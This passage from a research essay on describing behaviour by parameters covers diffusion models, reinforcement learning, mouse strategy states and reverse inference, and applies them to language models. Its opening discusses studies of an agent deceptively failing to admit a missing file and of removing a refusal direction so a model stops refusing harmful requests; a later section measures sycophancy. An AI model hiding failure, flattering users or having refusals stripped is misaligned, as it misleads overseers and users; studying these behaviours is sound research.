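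The intervention is evidence that the directions affect whether an agent admits failure, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show. It doesn't establish that they represent an intention to deceive, because they might instead reflect how strongly the agent tends to keep going after a setback, or whether it has registered that the file is missing. Similarly, in research on refusal, Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction and the model stopped refusing harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Gupta and colleagues count this as causal evidence, but later experiments by Zhao and colleagues separated the refusal direction from the harmfulness direction.

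Researchers could test Li and colleagues' directions in a similar way, by steering an agent in tasks where it can persist without being dishonest, such as searching for a file that is hard to find but does exist. If steering towards honesty made the agent give up early and report that the file was missing, the directions would have more to do with persistence than with deception.

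## Describing behaviour by parameters before looking for mechanisms

Li and colleagues labelled each run of an agent as honest or deceptive, which is too coarse to show whether their directions affect honesty or persistence. For a finer description, researchers could count how many times the agent searches before giving up, make a file progressively harder to find, or fit a model in which persistence and readiness to admit failure are separate quantities. All three methods parameterise behaviour, but they rule out different explanations.

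### Measuring, grading and modelling

*Measuring a continuous quantity* means recording a number instead of a label, such as a rat's speed instead of "freezing" or "darting". Gruene and colleagues used a threshold speed to decide what counted as a dart. With the recorded speeds, a researcher can check whether fast movements form a separate group or blend gradually into ordinary running, and whether the difference between males and females remains at other thresholds. This can rule out the choice of threshold as the source of a result, but it doesn't explain why the rat runs.

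*Varying a task condition in graded steps* shows how behaviour depends on that condition. Suppose a mouse has to lick right when a stimulus appears on the right and left when it appears on the left, and that

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}},$$

where $x$ is the strength of the stimulus (negative if it is on the left), $w$ is how much the mouse relies on it, and $b$ is the mouse's bias towards the right. If the experimenter only ever shows a stimulus of strength 1, a mouse with $w=1$ and no bias licks right on 73% of trials. So does a mouse that ignores the stimulus and has a bias of 1. At strength −1, the first mouse licks right on 27% of trials and the second still does so on 73%. Testing several strengths therefore rules out pure bias, and also shows whether a curve of this shape fits at all.

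The numbers $w$ and $b$ summarise a curve, and nothing in the brain has to correspond to them. *Fitting a process model* goes further, because the model's parameters are supposed to stand for separate processes, such as gathering evidence and deciding when to stop. The fit can rule out a change in one process as the explanation when that change would have left a different pattern in the data, but only if the model is roughly right.

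### Caution and weak evidence

The best-known process model of simple choices is the drift-diffusion model from Wagenmakers and colleagues' example, in which noisy evidence $x$ builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. von Krause and Radev (2022) write the change in evidence over a short time $dt$ as

$$dx = v\,dt + \xi\sqrt{dt},$$

where $\xi$ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Here $v$ is the *drift rate* (how fast evidence for the right answer builds up on average), and the distance between the boundaries, $a$, is the *boundary separation*. As *The Mapping Between Transformed Reaction Time Costs and Models of Processing* explains, very cautious people require more evidence, so they make fewer errors but take longer.

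If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries, the probability of a correct answer and the mean decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{2}\right).$$

The table applies these formulas to four invented people.

| Person | $v$ | $a$ | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| Much more cautious | 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 1.36 s |
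| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 73.1% | 0.92 s |
| Slightly more cautious | 1 | 2.27 | 90.6% | 0.92 s |

The last two people are equally slow, so a researcher who recorded only time could not tell them apart. Their accuracy reveals the difference, because weak evidence makes people slower and less accurate, while caution makes them slower and more accurate. Rearranging the formulas gives

$$av = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad \frac{a}{v} = \frac{2T}{2P-1}.$$

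For the person with weaker evidence, $av$ is 1 and $a/v$ is 4, so $a$ must be 2 and $v$ must be 0.5.

Real response times also include *non-decision time*, the time people spend taking in the stimulus and moving their hand. Someone who matched the comparison person in $v$ and $a$ but pressed the key 0.16 seconds later would seem as slow as the last two people. Researchers separate this third cause from the other two by using the spread of response times, because a constant delay leaves the spread unchanged, whereas caution and weak evidence both increase it.

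The category "slow responding" covers weak evidence, a long non-decision time and extra caution, which would lead a neuroscientist to look in different places. Weak evidence might come from a problem in perception or memory, and a long non-decision time might come from a problem in early vision or movement. Extra caution might reflect a strategy, with no problem in any of these processes.

### Slower responses in old age

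Older people respond more slowly than younger people in many simple tasks, and psychologists often took this to mean that they think more slowly. Roger Ratcliff and colleagues fitted diffusion models and repeatedly found that older adults emphasise accuracy over speed more than younger adults do. *Task Inhibition and Response Inhibition in Older vs. Younger Adults* reports a similar pattern. Its older participants were slower but made fewer errors, and their drift rates, which reflect the quality of evidence, did not differ from those of younger participants. If the quality of their evidence had generally declined, they would normally have made more errors.

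A meta-analysis, *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, estimates the age difference behind each of the three explanations. Older and younger adults differed by 1.673 standard deviations in non-decision time and 0.731 in boundary separation, regardless of the task. Older adults had lower drift rates in perceptual and memory tasks but higher ones when deciding whether letters formed a word, perhaps because they have had more practice at reading. So the studies don't support a single "mental speed" that declines with age in every task.

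Most of these studies compared students with people over 60 and left out the decades between. von Krause and Radev filled the gap with online data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80. Participants sorted words and images into categories such as "good" and "bad" or "Black person" and "White person", in a test that psychologists designed to measure implicit racial bias. In the harder of its two conditions, the average yearly changes were roughly as follows:

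| Measure | From about 20 to 60 | After about 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | +0.006 s | +0.022 s |
| Drift rate | Almost none | −0.020 |
| Boundary separation | +0.011 | +0.021 |
| Non-decision time | +0.002 s | +0.002 s |

The exact ages at which the trends changed differed between measures. Drift rate, for instance, kept rising slightly until about 30.

Over 40 years, boundary separation rises by about 0.44 and non-decision time by about 0.08 seconds. If boundary separation starts at 1.8 and drift rate stays at the sample average of 1.58, the formulas show that the rise in boundary separation adds about 0.16 seconds to the average response time. The longer non-decision time brings the total to 0.24 seconds, which matches 40 years of slowing at 0.006 seconds a year. The match isn't independent evidence, because the parameters came from the same response times, but it shows that slowing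 before 60 doesn't require a fall in drift rate.

The study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following them as they aged. It also used a single task, in which drift rates partly reflect how strongly people associate the categories. In contrast, *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* found that drift rates in many tasks rose until about 30 and then fell steadily until about 60. This analysis was exploratory but covered a wider range of tasks. The evidence for greater caution and longer non-decision times is therefore firmer than the evidence that drift rate stays level until 60.

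Researchers have used these parameters to look for causes in the brain. *Age-related fornix decline predicts conservative response strategy-based slowing in perceptual decision-making* again found that older participants had wider boundaries than younger ones but similar drift rates. Their non-decision times were also longer, but the wider boundaries contributed most to the slowing. The study links this cautious strategy to decline in the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. A researcher who had equated slow responses with weak evidence would have interpreted the same link as a sign that the fornix helps people process what they see.

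### Working memory counted as reinforcement learning

Fitted models have also changed how psychologists explain learning from rewards. In a typical experiment, a person sees a picture, presses one of several keys and finds out whether the choice was right. *Reinforcement-learning* models give each action a value $Q$ and update it after each reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r-Q).$$

The *learning rate* $\alpha$ sets how far the value $Q$ moves towards the latest reward $r$. The difference $r-Q$ is the *reward prediction error*, which neuroscientists associate with dopamine and the striatum. They therefore often treat a fitted learning rate as a measure of how that system works.

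People can learn which key goes with each picture gradually, through reinforcement, or they can simply remember which key was right. In *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning*, Collins and Frank (2012) varied the number of pictures people had to learn at once. Working memory holds only a few items for a short time, so it should help much more with two pictures than with six. They fitted a model that combined gradual reinforcement learning with a limited, decaying working memory. This model captured variation in behaviour that reinforcement learning alone could not, and it showed that the standard models had overestimated the learning rate.

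An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the true learning rate is 0.1, so one reward raises an action's value from 0 to 0.1. Working memory records at once that the key was right, which amounts to a value of 1. If the person relies equally on both, the combined value is

$$0.5\times0.1 + 0.5\times1 = 0.55.$$

A researcher who fitted only reinforcement learning to the first reward would estimate a learning rate of 0.55. With more pictures, the person might rely on working memory only a fifth as much as before. The estimate would then fall to 0.19, and learning would seem to have slowed even though the true learning rate, $\alpha$, was still 0.1.

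Fitting both processes also changed the genetic associations that Collins and Frank found. They linked a variant of the gene COMT to working-memory capacity and a variant of GPR6 to the learning rate. The GPR6 link appeared once they had accounted for working memory, and it makes sense because that gene is active mainly in the striatum. However, associations between single genes and behaviour often fail to replicate, so the effect of the number of pictures is much stronger evidence for two processes.

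Later work on dopamine shows why the distinction matters. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports that the accuracy of 92 people rose faster with practice when they had fewer pictures to learn, and attributes the faster rise to working memory. If researchers fitted only a reinforcement learning model, they could mistake an effect of dopamine on working memory for an effect on the learning rate.

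The two processes also affect each other. Collins (2017) reports that working memory interferes with reward prediction errors. For example, if someone remembers which key is right, the reward is no surprise, and the prediction error that drives slower learning is small. So even if behaviour is correctly divided into two processes, their mechanisms may not be independent.

Collins has since questioned whether the slower process is reinforcement learning. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises her argument that people combine working memory with a slow habit process that repeats past actions whether or not they earned a reward. Someone who remembers which key is right will usually press it, so the habit usually strengthens the right response and looks like learning from reward. In a reanalysis of seven data sets, this combination explained behaviour best. If she is right, the learning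 rate that remained after the 2012 correction doesn't measure learning from rewards either, and researchers who looked for neurons that update values in this task would be looking for a mechanism the behaviour doesn't require.

### Strategies hidden in an average

Both of these models assume that, apart from learning, a person behaves in the same way throughout an experiment. In 2022, Ashwood and colleagues showed that this is often false for mice making simple perceptual choices. The mice switched between strategies that lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, often several times in a session. They relied heavily on the stimulus in an "engaged" state, but in several biased states they favoured particular responses and made many more errors. Ashwood and colleagues used this switching to explain why even well-trained mice make errors on easy trials, which researchers had usually attributed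 to occasional lapses of attention.

They used a GLM-HMM, which *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes as a hidden Markov model whose states are different rules for making decisions. MoSeq uses the same kind of model for movement. In the GLM-HMM, each state has its own version of the curve for the licking mouse, with its own $w$ and $b$. An engaged state has a large $w$ and a $b$ near zero, while a biased state has a small $w$ and a $b$ far from zero.

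An average curve can hide these states. Suppose a mouse is engaged on 60% of trials and always correct on the easy ones, but always licks left on another 20% and always licks right on the remaining 20%. It will lick right on 80% of easy right-hand trials and 20% of easy left-hand ones. A mouse that paid attention on a random 60% of trials and guessed on the rest would produce the same percentages. Only the order of the trials distinguishes them, because the first mouse makes its errors in long runs on the same side.

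If silencing some neurons disrupts only the choices a mouse makes while engaged, averaging over the whole session makes the effect look smaller. Researchers might also mistake a change in how often the mouse is engaged for a change in how well it sees. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* cites earlier evidence that mice depend on different neural circuits in different states, a difference researchers would miss if they pooled all the trials.

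Other methods and measurements support the idea of changing states. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* fitted rats' choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model whose parameters could switch between states. For every rat, the model's states matched those of a GLM-HMM better than chance. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* also found that mice switched between performance states in both a hearing and a vision task, and reported that their arousal and movements predicted these changes. Some of the neural activity that Musall and colleagues attributed to uninstructed movement might therefore reflect how engaged a mouse is.

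Hidden Markov models assume that behaviour consists of distinct states. If a mouse's attention faded steadily over an hour, the model would still divide the decline into steps. Agreement between two models that share this assumption therefore doesn't test whether it is true.

Identifying the right strategy from behaviour also does not establish which brain signals produce it. Neuroscience News' *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies* describes an experiment by Fanny Cazettes and colleagues in which mice searched for rewards in a virtual environment. The mice's brains could compute the quantities needed for several strategies at once. A researcher could therefore find a signal that fits one strategy even though the mouse was using another.

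### Movement parameters that vary together

Continuous measurements can also mislead when several of them change together. From the 1980s, neuroscientists described cells in the motor cortex by their *tuning*, meaning how their firing varies with a parameter such as the direction in which a monkey moves its hand. If a cell fires most during leftward reaches, its preferred direction is left. Researchers later reported cells tuned to position, speed, acceleration and many other parameters, which seemed to show what the motor cortex controls.

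In the usual experiment, a monkey reaches from a central point to one of eight targets. *Compositionality in neural control* points out that the direction of the hand's velocity, its initial acceleration and the position of the target vary together in this task. When the monkey reaches left, all three are to the left, so a cell related to any one of them will seem tuned to the others.

Freer movement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In tasks where monkeys scribbled, the parameters were less tightly linked, but scribbling is partly repetitive. Suppose the hand moves back and forth so that its position is

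$$x(t) = \sin(\omega t).$$

When position varies as $x(t) = \sin(\omega t)$, velocity is $\omega\cos(\omega t)$ and acceleration is $-\omega^2 x(t)$. Acceleration is therefore proportional to position, with the opposite sign, and velocity is proportional to the position a quarter of a cycle later. Because neurons fire before the movement they help to cause, researchers usually allow for a delay between firing and movement. If they can choose any delay, position will fit the activity of a velocity-following cell as well as velocity does.

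Reimer and Hatsopoulos (2009), in *The Problem of Parametric Neural Coding in the Motor System*, contrast this with early vision and hearing, where theory gives reasons to think that tuning to parameters such as edge orientation is fundamental to what the area does. They argue that this reasoning does not carry over to the motor system. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* adds their observation that a cell's tuning changes over time, and describes an alternative in which each cell responds to a short path of movement rather than to the direction at one moment. "Direction" and "speed" would then be the researcher's descriptions of the path, with no separate signal for either.

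Experimenters can design tasks that separate some parameters. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* describes how Kakei and colleagues trained monkeys to make the same movements while gripping a handle in three different postures, which changed the muscles involved. About half of the recorded cells kept the same preferred direction, suggesting that the motor cortex represents both movements and muscles. But in other experiments, changing the load on the arm changed the preferred direction of most cells, so conclusions about what the motor cortex represents depended on which other variables the task allowed to change.

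Later work moved from single cells to patterns of activity across many cells. Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024), in *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, recorded neural activity in three monkeys as they reached for successive, randomly placed targets. Each movement direction corresponded to a fixed path of activity across the population, and movement speed corresponded to how fast the activity travelled along that path. Direction and speed may therefore be good parameters for describing the population's activity even if no single cell is devoted to either.

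### Models that fit for the wrong reason

A process model can fit well and still divide behaviour wrongly. Psychologists have used a two-stage gambling task to separate *model-free* learning, which repeats actions that led to rewards, from *model-based* learning, which uses knowledge of how the task works. Each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but occasionally to the other. After a win that follows one of these rare moves, a model-free learner tends to repeat the first choice, while a model-based learner tends to switch because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning stage.

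Most people appear to use a mixture of model-based and model-free reasoning, and researchers have fitted a weight that measures the mixture. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task* reports that someone who uses only model-based reasoning but misunderstands the task can easily appear to use a mixture. It also reports ample evidence that participants misunderstand the task. A neuroscientist looking for the brain's model-free system could therefore be studying people who weren't using it, because the fitted model had no parameter for misunderstanding the task.

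A similar problem affects a model of memory that divides recognition into a graded sense of familiarity and an all-or-none process called recollection. The model treats an excess of very confident answers as evidence of recollection. *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence* describes a test with two conditions that produced equal overall performance. People always had to remember three items in one condition, and between one and six in the other. The varied condition produced more highly confident answers because some trials were very easy. The model attributed these answers to recollection, although they came from mixing easy and hard trials rather than from an extra process.

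Even a useful parameter may not mean the same thing in every task (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022, *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*). One reason is that the best learning rate depends on the environment. If rewards change often, a high rate lets a person keep up, but if they are stable and noisy, a low rate averages out the noise. Someone who adapts well will have a different learning rate in each kind of task. A researcher who treated the rate as a fixed property of the person's dopamine system would mistake this adaptation for a change in that system.

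Judged by the drift rates in the meta-analysis, older people process evidence less well than younger people in memory tasks but better in tasks with words. Within a single task, *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* found that older adults had clearly higher drift rates than younger adults for real words, but not for invented ones. Drift rate in such a task seems to reflect knowledge of words as well as general speed.

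### Checking the parameters

*Parameter recovery* is the most basic check. Researchers choose parameter values, simulate behaviour from them, fit the model to the simulated data and see whether they get the original values back. Reinforcement learning shows how this can fail. In many models, the log-odds of repeating an action are $\beta Q$, where $\beta$ sets how consistently the person chooses the better option. After one reward of 1, the value is $\alpha$, so the choice depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$:

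| | $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=10$ | $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds after one reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds after two rewards | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A slow but consistent learner and a fast but erratic one can behave identically after one reward and still similarly after two. If the experiment contains too few informative trials, researchers fitting the model could mistake one for the other. Parameter recovery would reveal this problem before anyone tried to relate the learning rate $\alpha$ to the brain. But it only tests whether researchers could estimate the parameters if the model were true, so the two-stage task could pass this check and still mislead them.

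*Model comparison* addresses that weakness by asking which of several models best predicts data that the researchers did not use for fitting. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, show why the choice of candidates matters. Their 862 participants repeatedly chose among four actions whose rewards drifted over time. The researchers compared many versions of reinforcement learning and picked the best, which had six parameters. They then tested it against two more flexible models on people whom none of the models had seen:

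| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Best reinforcement-learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with neural networks in place of its equations | 60.8% |
| General recurrent neural network | 68.3% |

The first comparison would have produced a best-fitting model however people behaved. The recurrent network, which can keep a rich record of past trials, showed how much predictable behaviour that model missed. The intermediate model could learn any rule for updating an action's value from the latest reward and the old value, yet it did no better than the original equations. The problem was therefore the models' structure, because a single running value for each action did not retain enough about the past. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that successful models need separate, flexible memory variables.

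They also checked *model recovery* by simulating behaviour from each model and confirming that the comparison could generally identify which model had produced it. It could do so because the less flexible models could not imitate the more flexible ones. Without this check, a researcher cannot know whether winning the comparison is evidence for a model. The recurrent network is a poor guide to mechanism because its internal workings are hard to interpret, but it gives researchers an estimate of how much of the behaviour a better explanation should predict.

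A parameter must also be *reliable*, meaning that measuring the same person twice should give similar values. In the ageing study, each person completed only 60 trials in each condition, too few for von Krause and Radev to compare estimates from two halves of the data. Someone whose true accuracy is 88.1% could easily score from 80% to 96% on 60 trials. An estimate of $av$ from the diffusion formulas could then fall between about 1.4 and 3.2, when the true value is 2. Response times narrow this range, but much uncertainty remains.

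This matters little when researchers average over thousands of people of the same age. It matters a great deal when they relate one person's parameter to that person's brain. Under the usual assumption of independent errors,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If a drift rate has a reliability of 0.5 and a brain measurement one of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as only 0.32. A weak correlation may then reflect a noisy parameter, and a small study could miss the relation altogether.

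### Parameters for language models

Interpretability researchers already use continuous measures, such as Zhang and Nanda's logit difference and the 2026 measure of sycophantic praise. They also use graded conditions. Rai and colleagues varied the proportion of two tasks in a data set, and Vennemeyer and colleagues varied how strongly they steered a model.

Fitting a process model would separate explanations that these measures leave together. The drift-diffusion model doesn't transfer directly, because a language model that answers with one token does the same amount of computation however hard the question is. Signal detection theory needs only the answers. Suppose that a model judges claims made by users, and that two methods of training both reduce its agreement with false claims (the numbers are invented):

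| | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 40% | 1.9 |
| After method A | 80% | 15% | 1.9 |
| After method B | 95% | 15% | 2.7 |

A sycophancy score based only on false claims falls from 40% to 15% under both method A and method B. But $d'$, which measures how well the model's answers separate true claims from false ones, rises only under method B. Method A has made the model less willing to agree with claims, whether they are true or false. To find what changed inside the model, a researcher would look for a change in the model's general tendency to agree after method A, and for better use of information about whether a claim is true after method B.

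This analysis assumes that the model's evidence for true and false claims follows two normal curves of equal width. Researchers could test that assumption by recording the probability of agreement for each claim and plotting an ROC, as psychologists did for eyewitnesses. They could also vary the user's apparent confidence in steps. If confidence affected only the model's willingness to agree, $d'$ should stay constant as the user's confidence increased. If $d'$ fell, the user's confidence would also be weakening the link between the model's answers and the truth, and a single direction for agreement would not be enough to explain the model's behaviour.

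## Revising behavioural categories with internal data, and the dispute over which comes first

A researcher comparing training methods A and B would start with the model's answers and examine its internals only afterwards. Many neuroscientists think brain research should normally start with behaviour too. Others reply that most behavioural categories come from everyday language or early psychology, and that researchers should use internal data to correct or replace them.

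### The case for studying behaviour first

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argued that the study of behaviour is, for the most part, "epistemologically prior" to that of its neural basis. Researchers usually need to know what problem an animal is solving, and by what steps, before they can interpret its neurons. The argument draws on David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure or *algorithm* it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. An ostrich feather by itself is unlikely to lead anyone to discover flight, but a researcher who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask what feathers contribute.

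Krakauer and colleagues also point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can take part in several behaviours. An experimenter who triggers a behaviour by stimulating some neurons has therefore found a cause but not an algorithm. To write that the neurons are "involved in" the behaviour only restates the causal result. (This is close to the distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between causal relevance and causal role.)

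Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm that uses this difference. The signal from each ear travels along a delay line, and detectors respond when signals from both ears arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the signals coincide at the detector whose line from the left ear is 100 microseconds slower. The detector that responds most indicates the sound's direction. Neuroscientists later found delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone could have worked out what this circuitry does from recordings and anatomy alone.

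Research on electric fish supports them in a different way, because there the behavioural category was wrong. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. Experimenters typically applied distortions across the whole fish, which fish treat as signals from other fish. Prey distort only a small patch of the field. Researchers fully understood this only after tracking hunting fish in three dimensions and calculating the signals that reached the brain. When they then applied small, local distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processed these differently from whole-body distortions. Recording more neurons with the old stimuli would probably not have revealed this system.

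A third example is the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease, which results from a loss of dopamine. Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer asked in 2007 whether patients move slowly because moving faster would make them inaccurate. Their experiments suggested instead that patients are unconsciously less motivated to put effort into speed. Later experiments in mice found cells in the striatum whose activity followed the vigour of movement, and suppressing these cells made movements less vigorous. The human experiments help explain what the cells might do. But this research did not begin with behaviour alone, because neurologists already knew that patients lacked dopamine and that medication partly restored their speed.

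Yael Niv argues in *The Primacy of Behavioral Research for Understanding the Brain* (2021) that behaviour is often more useful than neural measurements for finding out what the brain does. She argues that a well-designed behavioural experiment can also constrain theories of how the brain does it. Collins and Frank's experiment illustrates her point, because it separated two learning processes without recording any neurons. Niv also objects to funders and journals that treat behaviour as secondary to neural data.

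In Rutt's 2026 podcast interview, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer again recommended establishing the goal of the behaviour first, then the algorithm, and then looking for the neurons. He mentioned studies of motor learning in which a learning rate and a retention factor predict people's movements, which gives researchers something definite to look for in the brain.

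When Rutt asked for an example of how to decompose a behaviour, however, Krakauer described experiments on cats that go back to the physiologist Charles Sherrington. After experimenters cut a cat's spinal cord, its hind legs could still step on a treadmill. Stepping can therefore be separated from balance and from coping with uneven ground, which need other parts of the nervous system. This is a good decomposition, but the experimenters found it by damaging the nervous system rather than by watching intact cats walk.

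Krakauer and colleagues also object that the ten seconds of activity with no player in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study are only a fragment of behaviour. An engineer copying the machine would study the positions of characters on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them. This would have given Jonas and Kording much better categories than the three game titles. Even so, a detailed account of Donkey Kong would reveal more about the program than about the processor.

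### Doubts about inherited categories

György Buzsáki argues for the opposite order in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019). Terms such as "attention", "memory" and "emotion" were introduced long before neuroscience, by people who knew little about the brain. Neuroscientists look for the part of the brain that corresponds to each term, which Buzsáki calls an "outside-in" approach. He sees no reason to expect the brain to be divided in the same way. He would start from patterns of activity that the brain generates by itself and ask what they do for the animal.

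The hippocampus is one of Buzsáki's main cases. Researchers have linked it to both memory and navigation, which psychologists treat as separate subjects. He suggests that one mechanism, the generation of ordered sequences of neural activity, serves both. In 2008, Eva Pastalkova and colleagues in his laboratory recorded from rats that ran in a wheel before choosing the left or right arm of a maze. Although the rats stayed in one place while running, their hippocampal neurons fired in a sequence that differed according to which arm they would choose. A researcher who had classified the neurons only as signalling location would not have expected this. The experimenters still needed the rats' choices to find out what the sequences were related to.

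Relying on inherited terms is especially risky in *reverse inference*, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is using a particular mental process. Krakauer and colleagues criticise a well-known inference about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. Many researchers concluded that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, although no separate behavioural test had shown that it understood anything.

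Russell Poldrack analysed reverse inference with Bayes' theorem in 2006. If $C$ is the mental process and $A$ is activity in the region, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)+P(A\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}.$$

An imaging experiment usually estimates $P(A\mid C)$, the chance of seeing activity when the process occurs. This is not enough to infer the process from the activity, because the region may also be active during many other processes. If a region is active in 80% of language tasks and 40% of other tasks, and the two kinds of task are equally common, activity raises the probability that the task is a language task only from 50% to 67%. If the region is active in just 5% of other tasks, the probability rises to 94%.

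The formula takes the category $C$ as given, so its result can be correct even when the category is badly chosen. In this invented example, the region responds mainly when people speak aloud, and half of the language tasks involve speaking.

| Task | Share of all tasks | Chance that the region is active | Probability of the task, given activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, spoken aloud | 25% | 90% | 60% |
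| Language, silent | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Other | 50% | 20% | 27% |

Activity in the region raises the probability that the task involves language from 50% to 73%, so the region looks like a language area. But the same activity lowers the probability of silent language from 25% to 13%, so a researcher who took it as a sign of silent reading would be wrong, even though the 73% figure is correct.

Poldrack and others therefore began to test the list of mental processes itself. Philosophers and neuroscientists call such a list, with the relations between its entries, a *cognitive ontology*. One part of the list concerns cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal. Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) trained classifiers to identify several of its supposed components from patterns of brain activity reported in earlier studies. Some components, such as response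 inhibition and working memory, were distinguishable, but task switching was hard to tell apart from the others.

This could mean that task switching is not a separate process and uses the same mechanisms as the others. But brain imaging may also be too coarse to separate two intermingled groups of neurons, or the experiments labelled "task switching" may have had little in common. Success would also be ambiguous, because if most studies of working memory used letters and most studies of inhibition used arrows, a classifier could tell them apart by the pictures people saw. The method is therefore better at raising doubts about a category than at confirming or eliminating it.

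### Finding states in a rat's brain

Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck (2022), in *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, came closer to what Buzsáki recommends. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of four rats that had learned to play hide-and-seek with a person in a large room, hiding in some trials and searching in others. Trials varied in length and in the rat's behaviour, so averaging over them would have removed much of the interesting neural activity.

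The analysis covered 13 sessions, with between 5 and 31 neurons in each:

1. Count each neuron's spikes in windows of 250 ms.
2. Reduce the counts to a few smoothly changing signals that the neurons share.
3. Fit a hidden Markov model to these signals, which assigns every window to one of 11 states without using any information about behaviour.
4. Compare the states with events that experimenters had marked on video, and watch the video from all the moments at which a particular state occurred.

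The states tended to recur at the same phases of the game. Bagi and colleagues compared them with 10,000 random rearrangements, and in every session the states matched the marked behaviours more closely than chance would predict.

In one case, a state matched a broader category than the experimenters' category of "darting", which meant galloping forward in a straight line. This state was the most likely one during darts, but the videos showed that it occurred during running in general. The chance of the state given a dart was high, but the chance of a dart given the state was lower, and this asymmetry makes reverse inference unsafe. If Bagi and colleagues had looked only at which state was most likely during darts, they might have called it a darting state.

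Another state occurred when the rat was in the open start-box, especially when it was peeking out, and when it peeked out of hiding places elsewhere in the room. The experimenters had not marked peeking as a behaviour. Internal data can therefore suggest new categories as well as correct old ones.

In a second set of recordings, rats either played or watched another rat play. Playing and watching produced largely separate sets of states. The watching rat's states were related to its own behaviour in 8 of 12 sessions, but to the other rat's behaviour in only 2. This gives little support to the idea that the prefrontal cortex mirrors another animal's play, although the recordings contained too few neurons to rule it out.

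The correspondence between states and behaviour doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex uses these categories. Musall and colleagues found that movement accompanies activity across much of the cortex, so the "running" state might reflect only the rat's speed. Bagi and colleagues describe their videos as a record of what happened while each state was active, not as a prediction of behaviour. To test whether the brain treats all peeking alike, researchers could label peeking in new videos without seeing the neural data, then check whether the state predicts it. They could also disrupt the neural activity and see what the rat does.

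### Grouping a language model's predictions

In language models, researchers can compare internal processing across thousands of examples without recording from a small sample of neurons. An early attempt came from Michaud and colleagues in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They conjectured that a language model consists of many separate skills, and tried to find these by grouping the tokens that a model predicts. For each prediction they computed the gradient

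$$g_i=\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i),$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting token $y_i$ from the text $x_i$, and $\theta$ stands for all of its weights. The gradient lists how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. If two predictions depend on different parts of the model, their gradients may not overlap, so Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions whose gradients pointed in similar directions.

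Some of the groups made sense to a human reader. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, and in another it predicted where a line of text should break. A researcher would be unlikely to list predicting line breaks as a behaviour in advance. But to form the groups, Michaud and colleagues assumed that each prediction uses only one skill, which they called "likely unrealistic". Predicting the next number in a list written in French, for instance, might use knowledge of both counting and French.

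In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt. They used indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. When an attention head connects two words, the method divides the information arriving at each word into *signals*. Each signal is one earlier component's output along one direction that the head reads. The method removes the most important signals until the head no longer connects the two words strongly. It adds the removed signals to the circuit and continues the search from the components that produced them.

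Unlike ACDC, this procedure does not average over a dataset or require a contrasting set of prompts, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand which examples belong together. To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, Franco and colleagues used the Jaccard distance,

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

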